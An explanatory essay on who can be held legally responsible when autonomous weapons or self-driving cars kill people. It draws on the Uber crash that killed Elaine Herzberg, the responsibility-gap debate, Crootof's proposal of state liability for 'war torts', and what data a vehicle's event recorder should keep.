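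In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the court held that soldiers cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their military service. This would not affect the farmers, but if the UGV had killed two American soldiers instead, *Feres* would stop their families from suing the government. *Boyle* might also stop them from suing the maker, which would leave them to rely on military death benefits.

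Foreign civilians face other barriers, because the law that allows people to sue the US government excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of both claims because the deaths arose from combat. Human Rights Watch concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons.

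### The state

A case against the state doesn't require a guilty person. If its armed forces break the laws of war, the state owes full reparation, which usually means money when the victims are dead. Crootof argues that this applies whether one compares the UGV to a weapon or a soldier, because the state deployed it either way.

The families would still have to prove a breach, and a mistaken killing is not always one. Crootof (2022) points out in a later article, also titled *War Torts*, that nobody is liable for civilian deaths that were unintended and lawful, however many there are. The army could argue that it tested the weapon, checked the square and set a time limit. The families could reply that it was unreasonable to let a gun go on choosing targets on farmland when nobody could stop it.

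They could also question the army's legal review of the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its member states to check whether each new weapon is lawful. A 2026 article in The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, discusses whether armies should repeat the review when engineers update or retrain an AI system that recommends targets. Likewise, if the UGV's software had changed since its review, no lawyer would have examined the version that shot the farmers.

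Even if the families could prove a breach, there might be no court that would hear their claim. Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, and only against states that have accepted its authority. When Crootof wrote in 2016, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted the court's authority in general, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them.

States sometimes pay voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner, without admitting fault. Crootof writes that the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, whereas Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected a correct identification. The families did not have to settle that question to receive the money. Between 2001 and early 2007 the United States also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan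 and Iraq. But when payment is voluntary, the army decides who gets money and how much.

### If someone could have stopped the gun

Now suppose the link never failed. The vehicle sends the operator a picture of the farmers and warns that it will fire in 20 seconds. The operator has a working stop command but does not use it, and who is liable depends on the reason they didn't.

| What the evidence shows | Operator | Commander |
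|---|---|---|
| The operator recognised farmers and let the vehicle fire | Probably guilty of a war crime | Guilty too, if they should have known and did not act |
| The operator had doubts but did not zoom in | Reckless, though this may not satisfy Article 30 | Liable only if a court finds that the operator committed a crime |
| The operator was watching a film | Negligent, so a matter for national law or military discipline | Perhaps negligent, if such behaviour was common |
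| The operator was checking a target for another of four vehicles | Probably not liable | Perhaps reckless, if drills had shown that operators miss errors at this workload |

A working stop command therefore affects the commander as well as the operator. The operator is a human subordinate who may have committed a crime, so Article 28 can apply to the commander again. The stop command also helps the maker, whose lawyers can argue that the army was relying on a person to catch the software's mistakes. But if the operator sent the stop command and the gun fired anyway, the families would have much better evidence of a defect.

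Armies have not settled how carefully an operator or commander must check. The Cove's article imagines an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended, while a legal adviser has 30 seconds to give advice. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not define the standard this officer must meet. A court would have to decide what a reasonable officer could have found out in 90 seconds.

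### The car that killed Elaine Herzberg

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was approaching at 45 mph (72 km/h). Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates crashes, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision. This table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

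| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
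| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but it held off braking for a second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently |

The software detected Herzberg in good time, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. Although she was walking steadily across the road, it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. The designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

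Uber had also deliberately limited the car's emergency braking. It worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting and did not alert the driver during that time. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber and Volvo thought that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle commands from both.

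That second mattered because the car was already close to its minimum stopping distance. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. On that road it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, so it needed 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres to stop. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly than the actual 63 km/h. In Volvo's simulations, its own system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, though Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

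Vasquez looked down six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her note unusual events, but its log showed no input from her during the last 19 minutes. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later argued that she had been reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

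The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, for failing to supervise its drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019).

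Uber faced no criminal charge. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. The company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, so no trial tested whether the software was defective. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The family could have used this to argue that a safer design was possible.

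Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a fatal crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

### The moral crumple zone

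Someone in Vasquez's position can become what Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest the machine takes the blame, even if they had little real control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had stalled, which means its wings had lost lift. The stall alarm fell silent when the stall became extreme and sounded again whenever the pilot began to correct it, so the right action seemed wrong. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed that alarm.

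Vasquez only partly fits the idea. She had control, since touching the brake would have disengaged the software, but she was not watching the road. Her conviction was reasonable. But the decisions to delay emergency braking and remove the second driver were also serious, and nobody faced a criminal charge for them.

On an armed UGV, the operator would be the crumple zone. An army that adds a stop command but gives one person four vehicles and 20 seconds makes it easy to find someone to blame, but not much more likely that anyone will stop a mistaken shot.

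### Is there a responsibility gap?

Elish worries that the wrong person will get the blame. Some philosophers argue that in certain cases nobody deserves it. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together, the arguments run roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
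2. A machine that learns, or makes its own choices in complicated surroundings, will do some things that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because punishing it would mean nothing.
4. So for some of the deaths it causes, nobody is responsible.
5. A war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it.
6. So armies should not use such weapons.

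Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

One reply is that commanders regularly take responsibility for risks they cannot control in detail. An artillery officer does not know where each shell will land, but knows roughly how widely they scatter and answers for the decision to fire. The commander in the farm case likewise knew about the software's error rate. This reply works well if the software stops learning before it is tested, because the army then uses the same program that was tested, but it works badly if the weapon keeps learning in the field or if the tests differed too much from the battlefield. For example, an error rate measured on soldiers and villagers in a desert may be useless for predicting mistakes on a wet farm at dusk.

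Accepting a risk also makes the commander answerable only for that decision. If the risk was small and the military reason was good, the commander has committed no crime, and the farmers' families still have nobody to hold criminally responsible.

Another reply is that several people can share the blame, as when the NTSB criticised Vasquez, Uber, Herzberg and Arizona's transport department. Spreading the blame is often the most accurate way to explain an accident, and it shows investigators what to fix. But a criminal court judges each person's own conduct. If five people each made a small mistake and the mistakes together killed someone, perhaps none of the five did enough to deserve a conviction.

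Crootof accepts that there is a gap in criminal law and proposes that states fill it by paying compensation. States would pay whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime, as long as there was a "war tort", a serious violation of the laws of war that causes harm. For autonomous weapons, Crootof proposes strict liability, so the families would not need to prove that anyone was careless. Domestic law already treats other useful but dangerous activities this way. An international tribunal could hear the claims, and independent officials could sue on behalf of people too poor or frightened to do so themselves. In the 2022 article, Crootof extends the idea to lawful harm.

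The numbers in the farm case support this proposal. One half-hour mission has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a mistaken attack, so its commander can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong. But an army that runs 1,000 such missions a month should expect about six mistaken attacks a year (12 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000). The state therefore almost certainly knows that civilians will die, even though no single commander does.

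The main objection is that payment is not punishment. Human Rights Watch argues that convicting a guilty person deters others and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing someone condemned. Money may not deter a rich army much. If each of the six attacks killed two people and the state paid $250,000 for each death, it would pay $3 million a year, less than the price of five vehicles at the US Army's $650,000 cap. The payments would need to be much larger, or each would have to trigger a public investigation.

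Crootof answers, persuasively, that strict liability would supplement criminal law, so courts could still convict anyone who acted intentionally or recklessly. The gap is a good reason to refuse weapons that nobody can test properly, but a weaker reason to reject every autonomous weapon, since ordinary weapons also kill people by accident without anyone being guilty. For the farmers' families, a law that made the state pay would be a clear improvement on the present one.

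### What the recorder must hold

All of this depends on evidence, and the army that might have to pay would normally hold it. The Uber investigation went well partly because the car had recorded so much and Uber handed the data over. Investigators needed the tablet's log to check what Vasquez told them about using the tablet, and without the classification history they might have concluded that the car never detected Herzberg.

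For the farm case, an event recorder on the vehicle and another at the control station would need to keep at least the following:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Original camera and sensor data, not just the software's labels | Whether a careful person could have recognised farmers |
| Each classification, with its time and confidence score | Whether the software was unsure or kept changing its answer |
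| The exact software version and a copy of its settings | Whether the army had tested and reviewed the version that fired |
| The area, time limit and target types, and who set them | Whether the vehicle kept within its orders |
| The state of the link and every command sent and received | Whether anyone could have stopped the gun |
| What the operator's screen showed and what else needed attention | Whether the operator had a real chance to notice |
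| Test results and warnings that the commander received | What the commander knew |

The Cove's article proposes a similar record for every strike an AI recommends. The record would name the model and include its confidence score, the evidence people used to check the target, and any doubts about the training data.

Storage should not be the main difficulty. A RACER vehicle collected four terabytes of data an hour. At that rate, the two minutes around a shot would take up about 133 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The vehicle could keep everything from those two minutes and a compressed version of the rest.

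But the clocks must agree. If the control station logged a stop command half a second before the vehicle logged the shot, but the two clocks could be a second apart, nobody could tell which came first. The Uber investigators had a small problem of this kind, because a communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before Vasquez took the wheel.

A recording can also mislead. Uber's video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds before the crash, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see considerably further than the video suggests. At 20 metres per second, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have needed about 52 metres to stop, or 2.6 seconds' warning. Judging by the video alone, even an attentive driver could not have stopped in time. Polk therefore recommended that an expert work out what the driver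 "would or should have seen". An operator's camera can mislead in the opposite way, because the vehicle may record a sharper picture than the one that reached the operator's screen, so investigators need both the recording and the picture the operator saw.

Even a complete log may not show why the software classified a pipe as a launcher. But if the army keeps the exact version of the software, engineers can run the saved pictures through it again, changing one detail at a time to find out what causes the mistake. They can then check for the same error in every other vehicle that uses that software.

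A UGV may burn, or the enemy may capture it. The recorder should therefore encrypt its data and send the most important entries to the control station while the link works. The vehicle could also send a short digital fingerprint of each entry. If someone later changed an entry, it would no longer match its fingerprint, and investigators could detect the tampering. Entries made after the link failed would have no such backup, so in the farm case investigators would have to recover the vehicle.

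An independent body should hold a copy of the sensor data and command log. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, and American law bars its reports from being used in lawsuits for damages arising from the accidents it investigates. This may make people more willing to admit mistakes, but victims still need access to the underlying evidence. An army could give its safety investigators everything immediately and release the data and log to a court later, when they would no longer help the enemy.
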